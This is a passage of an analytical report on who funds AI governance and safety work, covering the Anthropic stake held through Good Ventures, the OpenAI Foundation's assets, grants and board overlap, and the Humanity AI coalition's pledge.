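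The stake has since grown greatly in value. Forbes estimated it at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would have been worth $7.7 billion. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would raise the upper limit to about $12 billion, before allowing for the new shares Anthropic sold. The true figure may be much lower, but Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that the stake was expected to be worth billions. Good Ventures' latest available tax return shows total assets of $10.1 billion.

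Outsiders cannot easily see who holds the Anthropic shares. Moskovitz said they are "entirely in our foundation", and Berger said they did not literally go to Coefficient. Protos found that Good Ventures' tax return names hundreds of public stocks but groups private holdings under general headings, and does not mention Anthropic. The return may also cover a period before the transfer. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, a later return may list them by name.

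Moving the shares to a charity prevents the couple from spending the profit on themselves, but the institutional conflict remains because a higher share price still enlarges the budget for Coefficient's grants. In October, Coefficient reasoned that Good Ventures had to give up its interest in a small AI start-up to keep Coefficient's policy work independent. By that reasoning, a stake worth billions in a leading AI developer is a far greater threat. There are also personal ties that no rule about shares can address. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive.

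Critics have sometimes treated a conflict of interest as proof of bias rather than a reason to look for it. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed in a post with nearly 5 million views that Moskovitz's Anthropic money supports METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that this explains METR's favourable reviews of Anthropic. Protos reported the claim without checking it. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. The funding chain Bass describes is plausible, but it does not show that anyone altered a review. Moskovitz has also repeatedly said in public that Anthropic is moving too fast.

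The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* argues more broadly that safety groups hold back from criticising Anthropic for fear of losing grants and jobs. It overstates its case by describing Anthropic's leadership as roughly the sole funder of the field. Most of Coefficient's money has come from a fortune made at Facebook, and Berger told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The Center's own conduct also weakens its argument, since at least one past grantee was willing to speak out: Open Philanthropy used to supply most of the Center's funding, yet the Center has just organised a statement against Anthropic with more than 1,000 signatures. It is hard to know how many others kept quiet, and the worry will grow if Anthropic's founders and staff give away the sums they have promised. The Next Web points out that such money comes from the same handful of companies, however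 it is routed.

Coefficient could give away the Anthropic shares, as it now does with new ones. The Against Malaria Foundation could not quickly use all $12 billion, which is more than twice what it says it could use in six years. But Good Ventures could divide the shares among several charities that have no part in AI policy, or sell them and buy other assets.

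## The OpenAI Foundation: a funder whose wealth is a stake in an AI company

The OpenAI Foundation would have to sell almost everything it owns to end its financial stake in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, whereas Good Ventures could sell its Anthropic shares and remain a large foundation. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, so most of the people who decide how much it spends on protecting the public from AI also sit on the company's board.

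### How a charity came to own a quarter of OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors and pay them a capped profit, and most of its activity moved there. WTOP News, citing tax filings, reported that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. In 2024 the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions.

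OpenAI's present structure dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved its reorganization. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) points out that this put the foundation's assets far above the Gates Foundation's.

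The foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. Its 26% stake would not normally give it that power, so the power must come from a separate right. The foundation could therefore probably sell some of its shares and still control the company.

The foundation's wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's valuation. At the end of 2025 its holding was worth about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Investors put money into OpenAI in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. By December the company was seeking another $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, having earlier hoped for $1.4 trillion, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian report that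 draws on The Information and Reuters. At $1.25 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, although each sale of new shares lowers the foundation's percentage. That is $39 billion less than the same stake would be worth at $1.4 trillion, a difference larger than the foundation has ever pledged to give away.

None of this wealth is cash. OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. A company losing that much is unlikely to pay dividends, so to fund grants the foundation has to sell shares, borrow, or get money from the company or another donor.

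### From $7.6 million a year to $1 billion

In 2024, before the restructuring, the nonprofit gave away $7.6 million, about a quarter of it for AI safety. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists $1 million for a fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley, on aligning systems more capable than people.

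Giving rose to about $41 million in 2025, but the tax return for that year suggests that AI safety got almost none of it. The first round of the People-First AI Fund, which supports community organisations, accounts for $40.5 million. That leaves roughly half a million dollars for everything else, which is consistent with Manifund's figure of $0 for AI safety.

The $25 billion pledge of October 2025 covers curing disease and "AI resilience", the foundation's name for preparing society for the risks of AI. The March 2026 pledge of at least $1 billion within a year is broader, because it also includes jobs and community programmes. Even if all of that money counted towards the $25 billion, the foundation would need 25 years to meet the larger pledge at $1 billion a year.

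How much the foundation has given towards its $25 billion pledge depends on which programmes count. Its first two health programmes and its resilience programme come to about $355 million, or 1.4% of the pledge. It has a separate $250 million programme for the economic effects of AI, but Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes those effects as part of the wider resilience agenda. Including that programme would raise the share to 2.4%.

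By the late-September count, the foundation had paid out less than a quarter of the $815 million it had committed. Five announcements explain most of the total:

- $100 million for Alzheimer's research
- $250 million for jobs and economic change
- more than $130 million for AI resilience
- $50 million for the second community fund
- more than $125 million for public health data

These total $655 million. The other $160 million may belong to two programmes from September, one on AI forecasts for small farmers and one on voice technology.

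The December figures, with approvals up to $1 billion, are harder to trace. 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item of 4 December 2026, attributes them to the foundation's latest tax return. That return covers 2025, so it cannot record grants made in 2026. The figures most likely come from the foundation itself, and nobody outside it can check them until the next return.

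The foundation appears to have approved more money than it has announced. After the September count, the only new sum it had announced by early November was $50 million for a partnership on city services, which brought the announced total to $865 million. If approvals have reached $1 billion, about $135 million of that is for grants it had not announced by then or for programmes that have grown beyond their stated size.

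The foundation's giving is still small relative to its endowment. Private foundations must pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity and has no such duty, but 5% of $167 billion would be $8.35 billion, eight times its current pledge. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* quotes Don Howard, head of the James Irvine Foundation in California, calling the first community grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money to commit to nonprofits". The criticism was fair for 2025, when grants came to about one dollar for every $4,000 of assets. It is weaker for 2026, since few organisations could increase their giving more than twentyfold in a year and still choose recipients carefully, and the foundation has had to hire most of its staff at the same time.

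### Which grants the public can see

The foundation says much more about some programmes than others.

| Programme | Announced | Sum | What is public about the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, first round | December 2025 | $40.5M | All 208 names |
| People-First AI Fund, board's choices | June 2026 | $9.5M | Six names, without individual sums |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | October 2026 | $50M | All 163 names |
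| Public Data for Health | September 2026 | Over $125M | Detailed descriptions of example projects |
| Jobs and Economic Futures | May 2026 | $250M | First projects promised for later in the year |
| City services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | October 2026 | $50M jointly | Open call for proposals |
| AI resilience | June 2026 | Over $130M | Four subject areas, no names |

The community fund is the most open. Nearly 3,000 organisations applied in the first round and about 7% received money, with an average grant of $195,000. In 2026 the average rose to $307,000. Recipients include a legal aid office in California, a jazz workshop in Nashville and local newsrooms. Hardly any of the grants support AI governance work, and Associated Press (2025) reported that few of the first grantees were dedicated to technology.

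*Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) explains the health data grants in more detail than most funders provide. One project, OpenADMET, will measure how the body absorbs and distributes drug molecules, and will run blind competitions to test whether AI models can predict the results. Another will try to obtain the regulatory files of failed drugs and publish them so that later researchers can learn from the failures. A third, at the University of North Carolina, will collect data for personalised cancer vaccines. The article doesn't state the amount of any of the three grants, but it describes the projects well enough for a scientist to judge whether the work is sensible.

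Of the Foundation's programmes, AI resilience is the closest to AI governance and the one outsiders know least about. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs it. His June 2026 essay sets out four areas: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. On model safety, he wants independent institutions to evaluate models, public systems to verify that companies deploy them safely, and more alignment research. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem, which he now considers only one part of the task.

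Zaremba wrote that the first grants were "to be shared publicly soon". On 1 October the OpenAI Foundation still used his essay as its latest news on the programme. The foundation has announced a leader and a budget for the programme, but none of the ten most recent items on its news page on 5 November was a list of resilience grants, and none seems to have appeared since.

The foundation may have innocent reasons for not publishing these grants. Agreements may still be unsigned, and disclosing a grant to protect a poorly defended hospital network from hackers could reveal where the network is weak. Those reasons don't apply well to research on teenagers and chatbots, or to an institute that tests AI models. The foundation could publish the grants in those two areas now and hold back sensitive ones, as Coefficient Giving does. Publishing these grants matters more than publishing the jazz workshop's,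 because an evaluator that accepts money from OpenAI's parent charity may later judge OpenAI.

Without the list, readers also can't tell how much the foundation gives to AI safety compared with other funders. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for 2026 would make the foundation the second largest AI safety funder in the world. The June figure is about half that and includes pandemic defence and cybersecurity, much of which falls outside AI governance.

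The company also makes grants, which people can easily mistake for the foundation's. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute created. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 outside projects on economic opportunity and resilience. These grants will not appear in the foundation's tax return, and a company has no duty to publish a list of them.

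### The same people on both boards

Bret Taylor chairs the foundation's board and also sits on the company's. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, is a director of the foundation. In June 2026 every foundation director but one had a vote on the company's board, according to Inside Philanthropy. The exception was Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who attends the company's board meetings as an observer.

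The foundation has the formal power to dismiss the company's directors if they neglect its mission, but nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and would be voting on whether to dismiss themselves. The overlap does help the foundation oversee the company, since a charity's board that met only to discuss grants would know too little about the company to control it. Taylor has defended the structure as "mission-focused governance". That defence is stronger for product decisions than for grants, because a director who has just approved the launch of a model should not also have to decide whether to fund a group that wants the launch stopped.

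Kolter's position is the main safeguard. He chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews OpenAI's models and can require changes or a delay before release. OpenAI promised that a second director would join him as an observer on the company's board within a year. That person may be Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI. In September the foundation announced that Christiano had joined its board, whereas it had earlier said that David Vélez and Robin Vince had joined "OpenAI's boards", which suggests that Christiano is not a voting director of the company. Two directors without a vote at the company would still be a small minority of the foundation's board.

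The Novo Nordisk Foundation, an older foundation in Denmark, has a similar structure. It controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk through a holding company that has a little over a quarter of the shares and about three quarters of the votes. In October 2025, the month of OpenAI's restructuring, the foundation's board and the company's board disagreed over how quickly to replace the company's directors. The company's chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair took over as its chair. The foundation could overrule the company because different people led the two boards, a separation that has no comparable counterpart at the OpenAI Foundation.

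Novo Nordisk makes large profits and pays dividends, so its foundation can make grants every year without selling shares. The OpenAI Foundation's finances depend much more on what investors think OpenAI will be worth.

### Whether the grants help the company

Some critics see the community grants as public relations. The forum post *The OpenAI Foundation has announced its first round of grants* (2025) argued that the foundation had apparently chosen recipients to reach as many politicians' constituencies as possible. In a reply, Erich Grunewald called the list the most "PR-optimized" he had seen. The recipients are widely spread, with those of 2026 coming from 35 states and Washington, D.C. But a national fund meant only to help local charities would have a similar spread, and neither the post nor the reply offers evidence of how the foundation chose.

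Grants could also help OpenAI sell its products. Anna Makanju, who used to run global policy at OpenAI, leads a foundation programme that Inside Philanthropy describes as focused less on making grants than on bringing AI tools and training to nonprofits. In partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation, the OpenAI Foundation invites cities to use the most advanced AI in public services. A city that builds its benefits office around such a system may keep paying for it long after the grant ends.

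The OpenAI Foundation replies that the community fund is "product-agnostic" and that grantees can use any tool or none. The grants are unrestricted, which makes that promise credible, but it does not fully answer the objection, because OpenAI gains from almost anything that increases the use of AI. Still, the grants are too small to matter much as marketing. The whole $50 million fund is less than 1% of the $5.73 billion OpenAI spent on sales and marketing in 2025. Goodwill among charities, mayors and state officials is probably worth more to the company than any sales the grants produce, especially after two attorneys general had to approve its restructuring.

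The health data grants are easier to defend because the foundation wants the new datasets to be broadly accessible. OpenAI may train models on them, but so may its competitors and any university.

Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that tax forms are badly suited to judging whether OpenAI's nonprofit serves its mission. People look at the money, he said, but whether the product itself serves humanity is equally important. If the foundation's directors delayed a dangerous model by three months, that could benefit the public more than all of the year's grants, but the foundation's tax return would not show whether they had delayed the model or approved it. The return does show payments, such as one to a jazz workshop. To judge how the foundation uses its control, the public would need something like the minutes of the Safety and Security Committee.

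When the 2025 return appeared, a spokesperson said the foundation's shares would support its mission of making AI benefit all of humanity. This is the foundation's main public answer about its holdings, and it describes an intention. The foundation could be more specific by publishing a rule for when directors must step aside from a grant decision, or by letting people with no role at the company choose the model-safety grants.

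### Donations from shareholders and staff

The OpenAI Foundation holds more AI wealth than any other philanthropy, but others may soon hold comparable amounts. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 IPO price, KSL reported. The 5% of shares that Anthropic plans to put into its public benefit fund would be worth another $75 billion at that price. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees also own shares, and the company matches their gifts of stock with shares of its own.

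Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the valuations of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. KSL calls this napkin math, and donors may not give all they intend to. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, says that few technology executives have ever "actually managed to empty the safe". But AI governance is a small enough field that a modest share of the money could transform it. One twentieth of the $37 billion would be $1.85 billion, as much as Manifund's thirteen funders together expect to give in 2026.

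Many donors will have other priorities. The charities now preparing for the money include GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals. Altman owns no OpenAI shares, so a rise in their price would not directly increase his giving. His fortune is invested in about 400 other companies. He reportedly gave $14 million to a study of basic income, his largest known project.

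Anthropic's listing has made these promises easier to value, because its shares now have a public price. It has not yet released much money, because many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but was still raising money privately in December. A listing would give its foundation a public market for its shares, though selling enough to fund the whole $25 billion pledge could push down the price.

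Listing also makes the value of the pledges depend on the stock market. If Anthropic's shares fell by half before the founders gave them away, the $112 billion would become $56 billion even if every founder kept their pledge. A charity that had hired staff based on the higher figure would have to lay some of them off.

### Can this money pay for independent scrutiny?

A funder that owns part of an AI company can lose far more from a critical report than the report costs. If a safety audit found a flaw that took 1% off OpenAI's value, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion on the stake it held at the end of 2025, which is more than it has pledged to give away in a year. Its directors have a legal duty to the charity's mission and might fund the audit anyway. But every critical grantee would know how much its work could cost the foundation that decides on its next grant.

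A disaster caused by one of OpenAI's models could destroy much of the foundation's wealth, so the foundation has a financial reason to pay for research to prevent one. It has much less reason to pay for campaigns for stricter liability, stronger competition law or a pause in development, policies that could reduce the company's value even if its models never harmed anyone. AI company money is therefore easier to trust for technical safety research than for work on laws and corporate power. An organisation that does both could keep separate budgets for them.

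Zaremba's essay praises Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in the 1890s, as a model of how society made electricity safe. Its early backers were insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned down and so benefited from strict tests. The OpenAI Foundation is closer to a charity that owns a quarter of the electric company. It could still fund good tests, but it would need to stay well away from the choice of tester and the results.

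OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project shows how a company can fund outside research while limiting its own control over it. The UK AI Security Institute runs the selection, and a separate nonprofit, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the grant. OpenAI's $7.5 million is a little over a fifth of the fund's total, so other backers could keep most of it going without the company. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI as saying that its money does not influence the selection process. The company's 14 policy grants give outsiders less freedom. OpenAI invited the recipients to test, challenge and build on proposals it had published in April, so even harsh critics start from the company's agenda.

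Some organisations avoid the problem by refusing the money, as METR does with funding from AI companies. This is getting harder to do consistently, because Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation account for about $1.25 billion of the $1.85 billion in Manifund's forecast for 2026. A group that refused both would have to compete for the remaining third. Coefficient's main donors have a stake in Anthropic, but it depends on AI shares far less than the OpenAI Foundation does. The OpenAI Foundation could not easily adopt Coefficient's new rule of donating the AI shares it acquires, because it would have to give away nearly its whole endowment.

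Gifts from individual employees could make the field less dependent on any one institution. Several hundred donors are unlikely to agree on which critics to punish, and some Anthropic staff may well want to fund people who think their employer is reckless. But Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, including Daffy, and donors can give anonymously through these funds, so a watchdog that has promised to take no money from AI company staff could receive it without knowing.

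## Humanity AI: a $500 million pledge by ten US foundations

In October 2025, ten US foundations announced Humanity AI, a coalition to reduce AI companies' control over the technology, and pledged $500 million over five years. The five-year total is about half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 alone, but it is a large sum for funders who approach AI through rights, labour and democracy. So far, outsiders can trace only a small part of the money to named grants.

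### The members and their five priorities

The Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation co-chair the coalition, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). The other members are the Ford, Mellon, Packard, Doris Duke, Lumina, Kapor and Mozilla foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. Mellon and Doris Duke support the arts and humanities, Lumina works on education after high school, and Ford concentrates on inequality.

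John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said at the launch that the stakes were too high to leave decisions to a few companies and their leaders. The coalition chose five priorities: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Members must make grants in at least one of them, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). A foundation that funds only the arts can therefore meet the requirement without paying for any work on regulation or safety.

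The two co-chairs described the priorities differently on launch day. On labour, the MacArthur Foundation wanted AI to enhance people's work rather than replace them, while Omidyar wrote about giving workers tools to thrive as the economy changes. On security, MacArthur's examples were driverless cars and automated lending decisions, while Omidyar's were climate and energy. Neither described security in terms of losing control of advanced AI, the danger that most concerns Coefficient Giving.

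The coalition's headings are so broad that a member could count both a retraining course for office workers and a campaign for a law on lending algorithms toward the pledge, though only the grant for the campaign would fund AI governance. Even with a complete list of the coalition's grants, someone would have to sort them to work out how much of the $500 million pays for governance.

### Two routes for the money

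The coalition gives money through aligned grants and a pooled fund. Members make aligned grants from their own budgets and count them towards the coalition's total. They decide on these grants themselves, with input from the group, according to Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*. The coalition makes joint grants from the pooled fund. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a charity that manages giving for other funders, holds this fund as Humanity AI's fiscal sponsor. The coalition has its own executive director, Beth Goldberg.

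The clearest published example of aligned giving is the MacArthur Foundation's first set of eight grants, worth $10 million. The AI Now Institute, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics each get $2 million. New America, the Pulitzer Center and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth get $1 million each, and Data & Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group get $500,000 each. MacArthur calls these grants representative, but they add up to exactly $10 million, so the list seems to be complete.

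The grants' purposes vary widely. AI Now will expand its work on national security, the Washington Center will study how to measure AI's effect on jobs, and the London School of Economics will hold a global forum on AI and social science. Humanity AI says it supports efforts based in the United States, so the London grant shows how freely members can choose which grants to align with it.

The founding announcements did not divide the $500 million between aligned grants and the pooled fund. The best clue to the fund's size is in the Packard Foundation's grants database, which lists a 2025 award of $2.3 million over 60 months to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors for Humanity AI. If all ten members paid the same, the coalition would have $23 million for joint work, less than 5% of the pledge. The pooled fund has already announced $18 million of giving, which would leave $5 million for staff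 and four more years of grants. Some members have therefore probably paid in much more than Packard, or the coalition expects to raise more.

### Adding up the pledge

The table shows the sums that Humanity AI and its members have published in enough detail to use in an addition.

| Item | Sum | Recipients | Should it be added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur's first aligned grants | $10M | All eight named | Yes |
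| First pooled grants, May 2026 | $8M | All named | Yes |
| Open call for pooled grants | $10M | None named yet | Yes, as a commitment |
| Packard's payment to the fiscal sponsor | $2.3M over five years | Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors | No |

The sum has to exclude Packard's payment. The fiscal sponsor regrants that money, so adding it to the pooled grants could count the same dollars twice. The coalition has not explained whether its $500 million includes payments into the pooled fund, grants out of it, or both.

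The first three rows total $28 million, or 5.6% of the pledge. Excluding the open call, whose winners are unknown, leaves an itemised share of $18 million, or 3.6%. If the members spread their giving evenly over five years, they would have made about $115 million in grants by early December 2026.

Actual giving is almost certainly well above $18 million, because that figure includes no aligned grants from the nine members other than MacArthur. At the launch, the coalition told Fast Company it planned to fund the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which defends data privacy, and a labour centre at Berkeley that studies AI's effects on workers. Neither is among MacArthur's eight grantees or the first grantees of the pooled fund. Another member may have funded them, but a reader would have to search up to nine more grant lists to find out.

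Tax returns will be of limited help in tracking the pledge. Most of the members are private foundations and must itemise their grants on Form 990-PF, but the form has no box for marking a grant as part of a coalition. If Ford gave $400,000 to a group that campaigns against workplace surveillance, its return would show the payment, but only Ford and its partners would know whether they counted it towards the $500 million.

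The fiscal sponsor, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, combines grants from all the projects it hosts in one return. These projects numbered more than 40, according to an older description on the MacArthur Foundation's website. Members' own grant lists can also be out of date. In May 2026, MacArthur's list of its grants to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors ended in 2024 and included none for Humanity AI, although MacArthur co-chairs the coalition. MacArthur may have paid later, listed the payment late or used another route.

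The coalition could solve most of this by publishing a spreadsheet of aligned grants that lists the member, recipient, amount and date of each. Its members already have this information, and many publish it separately.

### How much of it is new?

MacArthur described the $500 million as "new investments". That could mean money on top of what the members were already giving, or grants they had not yet made. Foundations make new grants every year, so under the second meaning, the members' giving might not increase.

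What matters is how much the members would have given to the same causes without the coalition. If that amount is *b* million dollars a year, the additional money over five years is

500 − 5*b*.

If *b* is $20 million, $400 million of the pledge is new. If *b* is $60 million, $200 million is new, and if it is $100 million, none is. No member seems to have published its own share of the pledge or a baseline for its earlier giving, so outsiders cannot calculate how much is new.

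There is some evidence that funding is growing. When the coalition launched, MacArthur was hiring a director for AI Opportunity, a new programme on who creates, uses and benefits from AI. A foundation rarely creates a senior post for a programme it doesn't intend to fund. The pooled fund is also new, although a member could pay into it by cutting its own grants to the same organisations.

Other evidence suggests that the foundations would have given some of the money anyway. Three of the members, MacArthur, Ford and Kapor, helped pay for the 2021 launch of Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, which is now one of the pooled fund's grantees. MacArthur already had a staff member overseeing its AI grants in 2023, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

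The larger members could also meet their shares of the pledge without changing their grantmaking much. An equal share would be $10 million a year each. Private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, which for Ford's $16 billion endowment would be $800 million, so an equal share would take little more than 1% of Ford's payout. Ford could find that $10 million by relabelling grants it already makes under general headings such as justice. The coalition's pledge is probably a mix of new money and relabelled grants, but public information doesn't narrow down the proportions much further.

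### The first pooled grants

On 12 May 2026, Humanity AI announced more than $18 million in "new pooled grants". Accounts of this round disagree over whether nine or twelve organisations received $500,000 each. The right number is ten, according to the fullest list, in Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*:

- AI Now Institute
- Center for Democracy and Technology
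- Center on Resilience & Digital Justice
- Council on Foreign Relations, for its LEAD AI programme
- Distributed AI Research Institute
- Kinfolk Tech
- Partnership on AI
- Pulitzer Center
- Student Defense
- TechEquity

Ten grants of $500,000, plus $3 million for AI Civics, a new project led by the research institute Data & Society, add up to the round's announced total of $8 million. The $10 million held for the open call brings the sum to $18 million.

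The Mellon Foundation published its own version of the announcement and named only nine recipients of $500,000, leaving out the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice. The Omidyar Network named seven. Both introduced their lists with the word "include", so neither presented its list as complete. The Ford version and Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* both give twelve as the total number of first grantees, but Siegel names only ten. The other two are probably Data & Society and its partner in AI Civics, the Digital Public Library of America.

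The headline figure is more misleading than the count. The coalition had chosen recipients for only $8 million. The other $10 million, more than half of the grant money, was a commitment to hold a competition four months later.

AI Civics got the largest award, three eighths of the money approved. It explores how communities can influence the creation and use of AI, and in its first phase it will bring people together in libraries around the country. The other grants include work that clearly concerns governance and work that may not. The Center for Democracy and Technology lobbies lawmakers and regulators for civil rights online, and Student Defense will write guidance for colleges with few resources. Kinfolk Tech will use its grant to "reimagine how people remember through art, technology and collective power", which has no obvious bearing on how anyone builds or regulates AI.

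The Partnership on AI is a surprising choice for a coalition that wants to reduce companies' influence, because large technology companies founded it in 2016. It brings industry together with academics and campaigners, and a forum that includes the companies may get them to agree to standards they would ignore if outsiders proposed them. But funding such a forum is a different strategy from funding AI Now, which presses for public control over the same companies. The coalition has not explained how it weighs the two strategies.

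### The open call

The competition opened on 10 September 2026, and applications closed on 21 October. Humanity AI does not appear to have announced any winners by early December, so the $10 million remains a commitment.

The call covers education, labour, and the arts and humanities, but not the coalition's other two priorities, democracy and security. Applicants could still propose work on rules for AI within the three areas covered. Humanity AI gives the example of workers organising for enforceable standards on AI in the workplace. It also invites technical projects, such as audits and datasets that communities control, and efforts to resist AI systems that people feel have been imposed on them. Where a project depends on an AI model, the coalition will favour models with open weights or code.

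Grants run from $75,000 to $1 million and last up to three years. The fund could therefore make between ten and 133 awards, and it has not set aside money for grants of any particular size. Where feasible, it will pay the whole grant at the start, which helps small organisations hire. This should also shorten the gap between approval and payment that makes other funders' totals hard to interpret.

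The exclusions are stricter than those that seem to have applied in May. Humanity AI will not fund proposals that mainly teach people to use AI tools, promote particular tools or do research without community leadership and action. Some of the policy research it funded in the first round might have had trouble meeting that last rule. The exclusions also keep the call closer to AI governance than the OpenAI Foundation's community fund.

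Applications go through Lever for Change, which the MacArthur Foundation describes as its nonprofit affiliate. This gives MacArthur a larger part than the other nine members in a process that is supposed to be joint, though Lever for Change is a practical choice because it already runs a $100 million competition with MacArthur. Both MacArthur and the pooled fund have also given money to AI Now, Data & Society and the Pulitzer Center.

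### Two earlier attempts at joint funding

Foundations had pooled money for work on AI before. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a joint project of MIT and Harvard, received $26 million between 2017 and 2022. Its funders were the Knight and Hewlett foundations, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Luminate, which belongs to the Omidyar group. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, which cited a May 2022 report, the initiative's stated goal was to make automation and machine learning serve fairness, human autonomy and justice.

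The joint funding ended that year, and the funders went on to larger projects of their own. In May 2023 Knight announced $30 million for a technology ethics institute at Georgetown University, more than the joint initiative had received in five years. Hewlett now has its $100 million initiative on technology and security. Omidyar money still goes to joint funding through the Omidyar Network, which is part of Humanity AI. The earlier initiative was much smaller than Humanity AI, but its funding was easier to follow because all of it supported one project at two universities.

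The second attempt looks more like Humanity AI. On 1 November 2023, as Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke on AI in London, the White House announced that ten foundations had together committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. The foundations also planned a network to coordinate further giving. Their priorities included democracy and rights, workers, and holding the makers and users of AI to account. Six of the ten (Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard) later became founders of Humanity AI. The other four were the Democracy Fund, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund.

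The foundations that pledged $200 million in 2023 do not seem to have published a joint list of grants showing how they spent it. Six of them took part in the larger Humanity AI pledge two years later. Humanity AI appears to have taken over much of the 2023 group's purpose, but neither co-chair's launch statement mentioned the earlier pledge. If Ford, for instance, had promised money in 2023 and not yet spent it, it could have counted the same money again in 2025. There is no evidence that any member did this, but no public record rules it out.

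### Why give together?

Palfrey argues for the coalition partly because each member is weak alone. He told Fast Company that MacArthur could spend all of its $9 billion in assets on AI and still not come close to the industry's investment. He also said that the members each have "a slightly different angle" and that sharing what they know should make their work more effective. An arts foundation may know which performers are suing over digital copies of their voices, and a labour funder may know how unions have won similar fights. A shared fund can also spare a small nonprofit from applying to several foundations for the same project.

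Michele Jawando, who leads the Omidyar Network, argues that companies also have an interest in spreading AI's benefits, because people who feel used and excluded turn against a technology. She thinks companies don't yet have enough incentive to do so, and that philanthropy therefore has to support people who will press policymakers to create stronger incentives.

Outsiders can assess the coalition's growth more easily than its knowledge-sharing. At the launch, the coalition expected other philanthropies to join, but in September 2026 Humanity AI still listed only its ten founding partners. Newer funders may have contributed without publicity. If none has, the coalition has not yet achieved one of its founding aims, which was to bring in more funders.

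The pledge is small compared with the AI industry's money. Fast Company pointed out that $500 million was a quarter of the first funding round of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up. The pledge averages $100 million a year over five years, about what OpenAI spent on sales and marketing every six or seven days in 2025. It is also small compared with philanthropy that promotes the use of AI. In July 2025, the Gates Foundation, the Ballmer Group and others promised $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools to help public defenders, social workers and similar staff, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted.

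The comparison with industry spending matters less than it first appears, because most of that money goes on computing and engineers, and a policy group does not need a data centre. AI Now gives technical advice to lawmakers who otherwise often depend on the industry's experts, and one good memo before a committee vote can have more influence than its cost suggests. A $500,000 grant might pay three researchers for a year, which would greatly expand a small institute but make no difference to an AI company.

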